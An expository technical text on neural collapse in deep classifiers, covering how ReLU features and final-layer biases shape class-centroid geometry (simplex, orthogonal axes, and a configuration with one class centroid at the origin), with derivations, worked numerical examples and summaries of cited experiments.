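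Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes. The features of classes 1 and 2 lie opposite each other on one line, and those of classes 3 and 4 lie opposite each other on a perpendicular line, so the four form a square. Each class's row of W equals its feature. All examples are classified correctly, and the gradient is parallel to the current W and H, so gradient flow enlarges the square without changing its shape.

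The square can be folded into a regular tetrahedron by lifting one pair of opposite corners out of the plane and lowering the other pair. In the table, t measures the fold, and the total norm is the same in every row:

| Fold t | Logits for class 1 | Margin | Loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (square) | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.254 |
| 0.1 | (2, −1.92, −0.04, −0.04) | 2.04 | 0.247 |
| 0.25 | (2, −1.56, −0.22, −0.22) | 2.22 | 0.219 |
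| 0.5 (tetrahedron) | (2, −0.67, −0.67, −0.67) | 2.67 | 0.189 |

At t = 0 the loss has zero slope but curves downward. Ji and colleagues prove that every arrangement except balanced neural collapse has a direction like this, which lowers the loss while keeping the total norm fixed. They infer that gradient methods avoid the other arrangements, citing the same kind of saddle theorem as Zhu and colleagues.

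That inference has a gap, because the saddle theorems apply to points where the gradient is zero. The unpenalized loss has no such point once every example is classified correctly, since enlarging W and H always lowers it. Training could therefore follow the direction of an inferior arrangement to infinity. For this reason, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, call convergence to the simplex an open question even for balanced classes, and then prove it for a special family of starting points.

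The proof requires the number of classes to be a power of two. With four classes, there are three ways to split the classes into two pairs. The special initialization makes the logits a weighted sum of three patterns, one per split. In each pattern, classes on the same side of the split as the example get a positive contribution and the others get a negative one. Gradient flow preserves the patterns and changes only their weights. Equal weights give the simplex, while the square has one weight equal to zero.

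Garrod and colleagues prove that if all weights start positive and W and H are equally strong in each pattern, the relative weights converge to equality. A weight that starts at zero stays zero, so a perfect square remains a square.

Convergence can be extremely slow, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the logits grow. Suppose the square has a margin of 2 and the missing pattern starts with 1% of the weight of each other pattern. The equation that Garrod and colleagues derive implies that the margin must exceed 150 before the missing pattern reaches half the weight of the others. The loss is then below 10⁻⁶⁰, which no practical training run reaches.

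Ordinary initializations tend to avoid this problem. When W and H begin as very small random Gaussian matrices, Garrod and colleagues show that the logits approach a simplex while they are still tiny. The approximation improves with smaller starting values and more feature dimensions. Real networks can also move toward the simplex without explicit penalties. When Ji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without weight decay on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, all their measures of distance from collapse fell during training.

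### How freely real features move

All these results assume that the optimizer can move each feature without affecting the others. In a network, the features share the weights of the earlier layers. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of feature hᵢ with respect to those weights, and gⱼ the gradient of the loss with respect to feature hⱼ. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dhᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ JᵢJⱼᵀgⱼ.

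The unconstrained features model keeps only the term j = i and replaces JᵢJᵢᵀ with the identity matrix. This is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, so that each example has its own first-layer weights. Real images overlap, so a training step that moves the feature of one truck image will usually move the features of similar truck images too. The clusters that Yang and colleagues found inside merged classes reflect this dependence on the input.

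Zhu and colleagues tested whether the inputs affect the final arrangement by replacing all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, which removes any relation between an image and its class. They trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet-18s of various widths. The wider networks tended to reach lower training error and come closer to collapse. Networks with enough capacity can therefore approach the simplex even when the labels are random, as the model predicts. Narrower networks could not fit the labels, and the assumption of free features fails for them.

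In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with either the model's penalty on features or ordinary weight decay, and found similar collapse. Test accuracy was also close, at 99.57% with the feature penalty and 99.60% with weight decay on MNIST, and 77.92% and 78.42%, respectively, on CIFAR-10.

These experiments support the model's prediction of the arrangement large networks reach, but they do not show that such networks follow the same path during training or always reach that arrangement. E and Wojtowytsch similarly consider free features a reasonable stand-in for a very expressive network for studying which arrangement has the lowest loss, but not necessarily for studying how training behaves. For shallow ReLU networks, *CÆNL* (2026) cites a result by Hong and Ling that the conditions for collapse depend on the architecture and on how strongly the class signal stands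 out from noise in the data.

The strict-saddle theorem depends especially on the features being free to move. It guarantees a direction in which moving the features lowers the loss, but a network can move them that way only if some change in its weights does so. For instance, if a ReLU unit outputs zero on every example of a class, raising its output on that class might lower the loss, but no gradient from those examples passes through the unit to raise it.

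## Features that cannot be negative: centroids on separate axes

A ReLU feature has no negative coordinates. The dot product of two such features is a sum of non-negative terms, so their cosine is at least 0 and the angle between them is at most 90°. Class centroids are averages of features, so the same limit applies to them. Every angle in a simplex around the origin is wider than 90°, so ReLU features cannot form one.

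*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the unconstrained features model with non-negative features, classes of equal size and no final bias. If there are at least as many units as classes and the penalties are not too strong, the cross-entropy loss is lowest in the axes configuration, where all examples of a class share one feature and the centroids have equal lengths and meet at right angles. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for classes of any size, where the right angles remain but the lengths can differ.

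### Why right angles are optimal

The average of non-negative features is also non-negative, so the earlier argument for merging each class into one point still holds. It remains to place the K centroids. Take equal classes and no bias, and let g be the average amount by which the correct logit exceeds a wrong one, taken over all classes. As in Lu and Steinerberger's proof, applying Jensen's inequality twice shows that the mean loss is at least

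ln(1 + (K−1)e^(−g)).

The loss equals this bound only if the correct logit exceeds every wrong logit by the same amount in every class. The bound falls as g grows, and g can be written as

g = (1/(K−1)) Σₖ wₖ·(μₖ − m).

For a given norm of W, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that g is largest when the rows are wₖ = c(μₖ − m), with one positive constant c for all classes. The largest value is proportional to the square root of

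Σₖ ‖μₖ − m‖² = ((K−1)/K) Σₖ ‖μₖ‖² − (1/K) Σ μⱼ·μₖ,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes. The penalty on the features depends only on their squared lengths, so for a given penalty the last sum should be as small as possible. Unrestricted features can make it negative, and it is smallest when the centroids sum to zero, as in a simplex. With ReLU features no dot product can be negative, so the smallest possible sum is zero, and every pair of centroids must be at right angles.

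The centroids must have equal lengths to reach the bound. With these rows and right angles, the correct logit of class k exceeds each wrong one by c‖μₖ‖², and reaching the bound requires this difference to be the same for all classes.

With three classes, 100 examples per class and both penalties at 0.0005, the formulas of Dang and colleagues give the correct class a probability of 98.8% at the optimum when features cannot be negative, compared with 99% when they are unrestricted. The probability is lower because centroids at right angles need larger norms for the same margin.

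### Separate groups of units

The inner product of two ReLU centroids is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Two centroids at right angles therefore have no active units in common. If all the centroids are at right angles to each other, each unit is active for at most one class, and each class has its own group of units. Equivalently, if a matrix has non-negative entries and orthogonal columns, each row has at most one nonzero entry. Wang, Liu and Chen (2025) build an algorithm on this fact in *A Support-Set Algorithm for Optimization Problems with Nonnegative and Orthogonal Constraints*.

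Right angles alone are not enough for this. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both use both coordinates.

The separation also holds for individual examples. If a class centroid is zero in some coordinate, every example averaged into it has zero activation there, because non-negative activations average to zero only if they are all zero.

The name "axes configuration" is literal only when each group has one unit. Suppose three classes share four units and have the centroids

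- (9, 12, 0, 0) for class 1,
- (0, 0, 15, 0) for class 2,
- (0, 0, 0, 15) for class 3.

All three centroids have length 15, and every pair is at right angles. The centroids of classes 2 and 3 lie on coordinate axes, but the centroid of class 1 lies between two axes because its group has two units. Replacing it with (15, 0, 0, 0), and adjusting W to match, would change neither the loss nor the penalties, but the second unit would then output zero for the whole dataset. So the optimum does not determine how many units each class gets, and a layer with 512 units and ten classes could have groups of about 50.

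Without ReLU, nothing favors the separation into groups, because rotating all features and the rows of W together spreads each class over different units without changing any logit or norm. A rotation usually makes some coordinates negative, so ReLU rules out most rotations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, used this restriction to make individual units easier to interpret. They trained networks without class labels, using a contrastive loss that gives altered copies of one image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. With a ReLU at the output, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for a typical image, and the images that activated a given unit came from the same class more often than without ReLU. In one example, 86 of 512 units were zero for all images.

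### Recovering the simplex by centring

The right angles between the centroids are compatible with the simplex that Papyan and colleagues measured, because they measured it after subtracting the global mean. In the example with four units, the mean of the three centroids is (3, 4, 5, 5).

| Class | Centroid | Centroid minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 12, 0, 0) | (6, 8, −5, −5) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 15, 0) | (−3, −4, 10, −5) |
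| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 15) | (−3, −4, −5, 10) |

Each centred centroid has a squared length of 150, and each pair has a dot product of −75, so every pair has a cosine of −1/2, as in an equilateral triangle. For K orthogonal centroids of length r, centring gives squared lengths of r²(1 − 1/K) and dot products of −r²/K, so the cosines equal the simplex value, −1/(K−1).

The classifier rows also form a simplex, since each is proportional to a centred centroid. Class 1 has positive weights on its own two units and negative weights on the other two. With c = 1, a feature of class 1 produces the logits (150, −75, −75), which have the same 2 : −1 : −1 proportions as the best logits for unrestricted features. The logits therefore also form a simplex, even though features of different classes are at right angles. The angle between a row and its uncentred centroid is 35° with three classes and 18° with ten.

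Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, define a family of vector arrangements, called shifted simplexes, that includes both perpendicular vectors and the simplex. Each arrangement starts with K perpendicular vectors of equal length and subtracts β times their mean from each. The vectors stay perpendicular if β = 0 and form a simplex around the origin if β = 1. Centring them gives a simplex for any β. Values of β between 0 and 1 give angles above 90°, which ReLU features cannot have.

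### What the final bias changes

Centroids can also be at right angles without ReLU if the loss is squared error. This loss compares the logits with a one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The labels of different classes are therefore at right angles. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, found the best arrangement of unrestricted features for this loss. If the final layer has no bias, the centroids are at right angles and each row of W is parallel to its centroid. The centroids form a simplex around the origin if the layer has an unpenalized bias.

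The optimal bias in the second case is the mean of the labels, 1/K for every class. W and H then only have to fit the labels minus this mean. With three classes, the target for class 1 is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) instead of (1, 0, 0), and the three targets form a simplex. Massion and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the best bias is the mean label for any way of encoding classes as label vectors, so it is zero if the labels already average to zero.

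A penalty on the bias can give arrangements between the simplex and centroids on separate axes. Massion and colleagues write λ_b for its strength and define c = K√(nλ_Wλ_H), where λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on W and the features. The simplex remains optimal up to λ_b = c/(1−c). Above that threshold, the angles between centroids shrink smoothly toward 90°. With three classes, 100 examples per class and λ_W = λ_H = 0.0005, the threshold is about 0.015. The angle is 120° at the threshold, 101.5° at twice that value and 92° at ten times that value.

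These right angles come from the labels, and the features may have negative coordinates, so they do not imply separate groups of units.

Cross-entropy does not depend on the mean label in this way, because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. For unrestricted features, the optimum is a simplex with or without a bias. For ReLU features, Nguyen and colleagues state that their theorem also holds with biases. This is correct for three or more classes but needs a qualification for two.

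With biases, the correct logit of class k exceeds the logit of class j by

c‖μₖ‖² + bₖ − bⱼ,

and at the optimum all these differences must be equal. With three or more classes, this forces all the biases to be equal, and then the lengths as well. With two classes there are only two differences, c‖μ₁‖² + b₁ − b₂ and c‖μ₂‖² + b₂ − b₁. A bias without a penalty can make them equal whatever the two lengths are. The centroids must still have a dot product of zero, but one can be longer than the other, and the shorter one can even be the zero vector.

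### Right angles in trained networks

Requiring the features to be non-negative captures what ReLU can output but not how it passes gradients. Tirer and Bruna note that training would fail if ReLU were applied directly to randomly initialized free variables, because those that start negative would get no gradient from the loss.

Tirer and Bruna therefore add a layer. The free variables H₁ pass through a weight matrix W₁ and a ReLU, and a final matrix W₂, which has no bias, turns the result into logits. A negative input to the ReLU can now change when W₁ changes in response to other examples. For squared error, they prove that at the global minimum the ReLU's outputs for each class collapse to a single point, the class centroids are orthogonal, and the rows of W₂ are parallel to the centroids.

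The proof assumes that ReLU does not change the sum of the singular values of W₁H₁. Tirer and Bruna verified this in every numerical experiment but did not prove it. In one experiment, with four classes, 50 examples per class and 20 units, gradient descent reached the predicted arrangement from small random starting values. They also trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST with squared error and with cross-entropy. In both cases the centred centroids approached a simplex, which is consistent with the uncentred centroids being at right angles but does not test whether they are.

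Dang and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy on several datasets with classes of unequal size, including a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 to 5,000 images per class. They measured the centroids before centring. The distances from the predicted geometry became small, and the dot products between the centroids of the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 matched the orthogonal pattern. In these runs they penalized the features directly, as in the model, instead of relying on weight decay in the earlier layers. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that gradient flow with cross-entropy leads to orthogonal centroids in two-layer ReLU networks without an explicit penalty, but only for a special kind of well-separated data.

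Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, made the most extensive measurements of uncentred centroids, but with the supervised contrastive loss instead of cross-entropy. This loss uses no final layer or logits. It compares the features of pairs of examples directly, and falls when features of the same class have larger dot products and features of different classes have smaller ones. Every feature has length 1.

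With ReLU, features are non-negative, so the dot product of two unit-length features lies between 0 and 1. This loss is lowest when the dot product is 1 for every pair from the same class and 0 for every pair from different classes. Both conditions hold when all features in a class are identical and the class centroids are orthogonal. Because all pairs can reach their best values together, the optimum does not depend on class sizes.

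Kini and colleagues give an example with three classes and three training batches, each containing examples of only two classes. Without ReLU, the best arrangement for each batch puts its two classes in opposite directions, but three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another. With ReLU, the best arrangement for each batch puts its two classes at a right angle, and three vectors can all be at right angles to one another.

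Kini and colleagues trained ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with the largest classes up to 100 times the size of the smallest. When they applied a ReLU to the features before scaling them to length 1, the average cosine between class centroids ended at about 0.01 in most runs, which is nearly a right angle. The features converged this way only if the batches mixed the classes enough. On CIFAR-10, they did not converge to right angles when every epoch used the same small batches, but they did when Kini and colleagues added one fixed example of each class to every batch. The ReLU did not reduce accuracy, which on balanced CIFAR-100 was 72.3% with it and 72.2% without it.

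These experiments show that deep ReLU networks can produce class centroids at right angles, but they are weaker evidence about cross-entropy training. The experiments scaled every feature vector to length 1, so a collapsed class could not have its centroid at the origin. Networks trained with cross-entropy normally don't scale features this way.

### Units that respond to only some classes

If a layer reached the axes configuration exactly, a single active unit would be enough to identify an example's class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's November 2026 counts of dead units give some idea of how close a network comes to this. The table gives the average number of units, out of 4,096, that were dead for a class at three stages of training. The last column counts units that were dead at the end of training for at least one class but not for all.

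| Dataset | Start | Partway | End | Dead for some classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 781 | 570 | 1,058 | 2,446 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 857 | 412 | 1,207 | 3,230 |
| CIFAR-10 | 569 | 124 | 998 | 2,082 |
| CIFAR-100 | 819 | 227 | 2,278 | 4,095 |

The number of dead units fell early in training and then, in the terminal phase, rose well above its starting value, as expected if classes were moving toward separate groups of units. But Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto describe their results as purely correlational. They did not test other activation functions or vary weight decay, and many units were already dead for whole classes before training began.

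The final counts are also far from the axes configuration, where every unit is dead for all classes or all but one. With ten classes, that configuration would leave at least 90% of the units, or about 3,690, dead for an average class. On CIFAR-10, only 998 were, so an average unit was dead for 2.4 of the ten classes. Even if the dead cases were concentrated in as few units as possible, at most 27% of the units could have been dead for nine or more classes, as the axes configuration requires of every unit. The corresponding limits are 29% on MNIST and 33% on Fashion-MNIST.

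The centroids may still have been nearly at right angles to each other. A unit counts as active for a class if it gives any positive output, however small, on a single example, and such outputs barely affect the angles. To tell whether units stand for classes, we would also need to know how strongly each unit responds to each class. These networks were trained with squared error, so the counts are not direct evidence about cross-entropy.

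A unit that responds to only one class may be unnecessary for recognizing it if another unit also responds to that class. In the four-unit example, removing the second unit changes the feature of class 1 from (9, 12, 0, 0) to (9, 0, 0, 0). With c = 1, its logits change from (150, −75, −75) to (54, −27, −27), so the margin shrinks by 64% but the prediction stays correct. The third unit responds only to class 2, and no other unit responds to that class. Removing it turns the feature of class 2 into the zero vector, so all three logits are equal and the network can no longer recognize the class.

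Experiments that remove single units from image classifiers have also given mixed results. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which reviews such experiments, the class harmed by removing a unit is not always the one the unit responds to most. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units does more damage in the early epochs of training than later.

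## One centroid at the origin

In the four-unit example of the previous section, removing one unit turned the feature of class 2 into the zero vector, and the network could no longer recognize that class because it had no final bias. With a final bias, a ReLU network can classify every training example correctly even if one class activates no unit in the last hidden layer. This arrangement, with one class centroid at the origin, is the origin configuration. For the same margins, it needs larger weights and features than the axes configuration when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two.

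The formulas and growth rates below are derived from the unconstrained features model with non-negative features, not measured in trained networks. They assume one example per class and, except in one case, no penalty on the final bias.

### How the bias identifies a silent class

When no unit fires, the feature is the zero vector and the logits equal the bias b, so the network predicts the class with the largest bias. The class whose centroid is at the origin, called the stuck class here, must therefore have the largest bias to be classified correctly. For examples from every other class, the weights W must overcome this advantage.

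Take three classes and two units, with the classifier rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2) and the bias (0, 0, 2):

| Class | Feature h | Wh | Logits Wh + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

Every class has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.240. The axes configuration can produce the same probabilities, so accuracy and cross-entropy do not distinguish the two configurations.

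If a class's centroid is stuck at the origin, the class has no within-class spread, because activations that cannot be negative must all be zero to average to zero. In a network that makes no training errors, at most one class can be stuck there, because two such classes would have the same features and therefore the same logits.

Without a bias, all logits of the stuck class are zero, and the network gives each class a probability of 1/K. The loss of the stuck class is then ln K, which is 0.69 for two classes, 1.10 for three and 2.30 for ten. Changing W cannot lower this loss. Even if the other classes reach almost zero loss, the mean over all classes stays above (ln K)/K, or 0.37 for three classes, so the failure shows up in the training loss. With a bias, it does not. Tirer and Bruna describe cross-entropy with a final bias as the widely used setting.

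### The cost of a given margin

Suppose the correct logit exceeds every wrong logit by the same margin m in every class. The cross-entropy loss is then the same in both configurations, and only the penalty on weights and features can favor one of them. With equal penalties on both, the relevant cost is

½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²).

For the axes configuration with centroids of length r, ‖H‖² = Kr². The smallest weights that give the margin m are W = (m/r)(I − 11ᵀ/K), with one column per class, so ‖W‖² = (K−1)m²/r². A longer r makes the features more expensive and the weights cheaper. The cost is lowest when the two norms are equal:

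axes cost = m√(K(K−1)).

No arrangement of non-negative features can do better. The previous section bounded the average gap between correct and wrong logits by a multiple of ‖W‖‖H‖. A free bias does not change that bound, because each class's bias is added as often as it is subtracted in the average.

For the origin configuration, let the stuck class be class 0, with bias m, and let the other biases be zero. For each other class k, the product of W and the feature must raise logit k and lower logit 0 by m each. So the nonzero columns of WH are the K − 1 vectors m(eₖ − e₀), where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Adding the same vector to every row of W would leave the probabilities unchanged, but the norm of W is smallest when its rows sum to zero, which is possible here.

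It remains to find the cheapest W and H with this product. Zhu and colleagues use an identity from matrix theory for such problems. The smallest value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) among all pairs with a given product equals the nuclear norm of the product, which is the sum of its singular values. Each column above has squared length 2m², and any two columns have dot product m². The table of these dot products is therefore

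m²(I + J),

where J is the (K−1) × (K−1) matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are m², which occurs K − 2 times, and Km², which occurs once. The singular values are their square roots, so

origin cost = m(K − 2 + √K).

The K − 2 smaller singular values correspond to the differences between the other classes. The larger one, m√K, corresponds to the direction those classes share, along which the weights must overcome the stuck class's bias.

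The identity allows negative features, so one must also check that non-negative ones can reach this cost. At the optimum, the dot products of the K − 1 nonzero features are

HᵀH = m(I + J/(√K + 1)).

One set of non-negative features with these dot products has a separate unit for each class other than the stuck one, with activation √m, and one more unit that fires on all of these classes with activation √(m/(√K + 1)). The weights from the shared unit lower the logit of the stuck class for all of them. Because of the shared component, the angle between any two nonzero centroids is less than 90°, with a cosine of 1/(√K + 2).

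| Classes | Axes cost / m | Origin cost / m | Extra cost | Angle between nonzero centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0% | only one |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 12% | 74.5° |
| 4 | 3.46 | 4.00 | 15% | 75.5° |
| 10 | 9.49 | 11.16 | 18% | 78.8° |
| 100 | 99.50 | 108.00 | 9% | 85.2° |

The relative increase in the penalty peaks at about 18% for seven or eight classes and then declines, because one stuck class matters less when there are many classes. The tilt reduces the penalty slightly. If the nonzero centroids stayed at right angles, as in the first example, the penalty would be √2(K−1)m, or 2.83m for three classes.

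These differences have little effect on the training objective. With three classes, a margin of 5 and both penalties at 0.0005, the origin configuration raises it by 0.0007. The cross-entropy, summed over the three examples, is 0.040 for both configurations.

### The two-class tie

With two classes, the two costs agree exactly, and so do those of a whole range of arrangements between them. To see why, give each class its own unit and consider the difference between the logits of class 1 and class 2. Suppose the first unit raises this difference by s on class 1, the second lowers it by t on class 2, and the bias adds β to it on both. A margin of m for both classes requires

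s + β = m and t − β = m,

so s + t = 2m, and the bias can make up for any split between s and t.

The cost of the first unit depends only on s. If it fires with activation a, the cheapest weights to the two logits are s/(2a) and −s/(2a), which gives a cost of

½(a² + s²/(2a²)).

The best activation satisfies a² = s/√2, which gives a penalty of s/√2. The second unit similarly adds t/√2, so the total is (s + t)/√2 = √2 m for every split. The splits range from s = t, where both centroids have the same length, to t = 0, where the centroid of class 2 is at the origin.

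For a margin of 5, three members of the family are:

| Arrangement | Length of centroid 1 | Length of centroid 2 | Bias of class 2 minus bias of class 1 | Distance between centroids | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0 | 2.66 | 7.07 |
| Unequal lengths | 2.13 | 1.60 | 1.4 | 2.66 | 7.07 |
| Origin | 2.66 | 0 | 5 | 2.66 | 7.07 |

All three score perfectly on the usual collapse measurements. NC2 holds for any two distinct centroids. The classifier rows point along the difference between the centroids, which satisfies NC3, and the decision boundary passes halfway between them, which satisfies NC4. The distance between centroids is the same throughout the family, so members with equal within-class spread also have the same NC1 value.

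A penalty on the bias breaks the tie in favor of the axes configuration, the only member of the family whose two biases are equal.

### How a spare unit can take the class out

When there are at least three classes, the stuck class can lower the penalized loss by acquiring a unit of its own. How quickly this happens depends on the gradient of its loss. Consider the objective

Σₖ loss of example k + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²),

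and suppose training has reached the best origin configuration, where the gradients of all weights, biases and nonzero features vanish. Let g be the gradient of the stuck example's loss with respect to its logits. A spare unit now has a small activation x on the stuck example, zero activation on the others, and small outgoing weights v. Under gradient flow,

dx/dt = −g·v − λx,

dv/dt = −xg − λv.

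The activation makes the weights v grow in the direction −g, which raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong ones. As these weights grow, they make the activation grow too. If y is the component of v along −g, the sum x + y grows at the rate ‖g‖ − λ, so the unit becomes established only if the gradient norm ‖g‖ exceeds the penalty λ.

The length of g follows from the conditions at the stationary point. Let q be the probability that the network gives each wrong class on the stuck example. These probabilities are equal because the other classes play identical roles. The bias has zero gradient, so the logit gradients of all K examples sum to zero. Each of the other examples must therefore give the stuck class a probability of q. Now let S be the sum of the nonzero features and w₀ the classifier row of the stuck class. Setting the gradient of w₀ to zero gives

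λw₀ = −qS.

Adding up the corresponding conditions for the nonzero features, and using the fact that the rows of W sum to zero, gives

λS = −Kq w₀.

Substituting one into the other gives λ² = Kq², so q = λ/√K. The gradient g has one coordinate equal to −(K−1)q and K − 1 coordinates equal to q. Its length is q√(K(K−1)) = λ√(K−1), and the spare unit grows at the rate

λ(√(K−1) − 1).

In the axes configuration, ‖g‖ equals λ for every class, so the gradient and the penalty balance. At the origin, the stuck class's gradient is √(K−1) times as long, and its total probability of a wrong class is larger by the same factor.

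The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in the unit's activation would take with λ = 0.0005 and gradient descent steps of size 0.1, as long as the activation stays small enough for these equations to apply:

| Classes | Growth rate / λ | Steps for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no growth |
| 3 | 0.41 | 334,000 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 189,000 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 69,000 |

Momentum of 0.9 would shorten these times by a factor of about ten, but training with three classes would still take almost five times as many steps as training with ten. With two classes, the rate is zero because turning on the spare unit only moves the network along the tied family.

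Growth can be much faster early in training, before training has adjusted the bias to identify the stuck class. If the network gives every class the same probability, ‖g‖ = √((K−1)/K), or 0.82 for three classes, which is nearly 4,000 times the late growth rate in the table. So a class with a usable unit at the start will probably leave the origin early. The slow rate matters mainly if a unit becomes available only after the bias has reduced the class's loss.

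An active unit does not help the stuck class if it responds equally to all classes. At the stationary point, the logit gradients cancel across the examples, so the unit's outgoing weights receive no net gradient. The units that other classes use do not help either, because the condition λw₀ = −qS means that their weights to the stuck class's logit are negative. If one of them began to fire on the stuck class, gradient descent would lower its activation again.

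The stationary point differs slightly from the arrangement in the cost comparison because its margins are unequal. The margin between two nonzero classes exceeds the margin between either of them and the stuck class by ln(√K + 1), which is about 1.0 for three classes and 1.4 for ten. This difference does not grow as the penalty shrinks and the margins widen, so the relative costs approach those in the table.

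A bias penalty lets a spare unit grow even with two classes. If the penalty has strength λ_b and the stuck class has margin M, the conditions above give a growth rate of λ_bM/√2. For λ_b = λ and M = 5, this is 3.5λ, faster than the rate for ten classes with a free bias. But with n examples per class and the loss averaged over all examples, the rate is smaller by a factor of √n, or 0.35λ for n = 100.

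### When every unit is dead on the class

The calculation above applies only if at least one unit has a positive activation on the stuck class. If every unit receives a negative input on every example of the class, small changes to those inputs leave the feature at zero, so the loss on the class sends no gradient to the units or to earlier layers. The loss still changes the final bias, which improves the classification of the class without moving its centroid from the origin.

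The origin configuration is then a trap for any number of classes. With one feature at zero, its W, b and nonzero features are already optimal, and no small change can make the zero feature nonzero. The strict-saddle theorem of Zhu and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that every feature can move freely. Tirer and Bruna's objection to applying ReLU directly to free variables concerns the same mechanism.

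Earlier work on the loss surfaces of ReLU networks proved that dead units can create such traps. Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, studied two linearly separable classes and a network with one hidden layer. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. (With two classes and a single output, the margin here is the output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1.)

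ReLU and the hinge loss both have kinks where the ordinary gradient does not exist, so Laurent and von Brecht also counted a point as critical if some weighted average of the gradients from the surrounding smooth regions is zero. They proved that, at any critical point in this sense, an example that still has a positive loss activates no unit with a nonzero outgoing weight, so the hidden units contribute nothing to the network's output for that example.

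In their simplest illustration, the network has two hidden units and no final bias. An ignored example has an output of 0 and a loss of 1, and small changes to the weights change neither. Such an example is the hinge-loss counterpart of a class stuck at a cross-entropy loss of ln K. If the network has a final bias and only one class activates no unit, that class can still reach zero loss, as class 3 did in the first cross-entropy example.

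Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. Laurent and von Brecht proved that with leaky ReLU, every critical point in their two-class setting is either a global minimum or a network whose outgoing weights are all zero. If both classes also have equal total weight in the loss, every local minimum is global.

Laurent and von Brecht describe a suboptimal local minimum with four classes in which a training example has a positive loss even though it activates units in use. Dead units are therefore not the only possible cause of traps when there are three or more classes. Laurent and von Brecht recover the two-class result by changing the training method. They give each class its own copy of the hidden layers, with a separate yes-or-no classifier on top, and penalize differences between the copies. At any critical point of this modified problem,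 the copies are identical, and any example with a positive loss on one of the classifiers activates none of the units that classifier uses.

Having more units than training examples does not rule out bad local minima either. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied two classes with a smoothed version of the hinge loss. They proved that, for any dataset and any ordinary feedforward ReLU network with at least one hidden layer, some local minimum has a training error at least as large as the smaller class's share of the data. A network that gives every input the same output, and so always picks the larger class, has exactly this error. The proof does not establish how often training ends in such a minimum.

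Liang and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears in some networks whose activation always has a positive slope. Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, is one such activation. Every local minimum of the smoothed hinge loss has zero training error if the classes are linearly separable and a single layer of such units connects the input directly to the output, alone or alongside a deeper network.

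Both lines of work count a minimum as bad if it misclassifies training examples. The origin configuration with a bias would not count as bad, because it classifies every example correctly. Its disadvantage is the size of its weights and features, which these losses do not penalize.

Without a penalty, the configuration with one centroid at the origin is not a stationary point of cross-entropy. For the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, Liang and colleagues proved that every point with zero gradient has nonzero training error. The final bias and the features of the other classes can therefore keep growing while the stuck class remains at zero.

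In a real network, changes in an earlier layer may revive a dead unit, which the simplified model does not allow for. Weight decay can sometimes revive one too. Suppose a unit is dead on the whole dataset and the earlier layers stay fixed. If weight decay shrinks the unit's incoming weights and bias by the same fraction, its input keeps the same sign on every example and the unit stays dead. If the bias is positive and not decayed, the negative contribution from the weights shrinks until the unit starts to fire.

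### How to detect the configuration

The simplest test is to compute the class centroids before centring and compare their lengths. A length of zero identifies the stuck class. A short centroid is not enough to identify it, because Dang and colleagues showed that the best centroids can differ in length when classes differ in size. For a ReLU layer, one can also count the training images whose features are all zero. In the exact origin configuration, these are all the images of one class and no others.

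The final layer's biases provide a second test that needs no images. With equal class sizes and three or more classes, the axes configuration has equal biases. In the origin configuration, the bias of the stuck class exceeds each of the others by its margin. Given a zero vector, the final layer therefore assigns a high probability to the stuck class in the origin configuration and 1/K to every class in the axes configuration.

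Zhu and colleagues use the norm of Wm + b to measure how well the bias b cancels the global mean m of the features. This norm is zero in both configurations when the margins are equal and the rows of the classifier W and the biases each sum to zero, so this test requires looking at the bias itself. They also remark that when ReLU makes the global mean nonzero, the bias becomes nonzero to compensate. In the axes configuration, Wm is already zero, so no compensation is needed.

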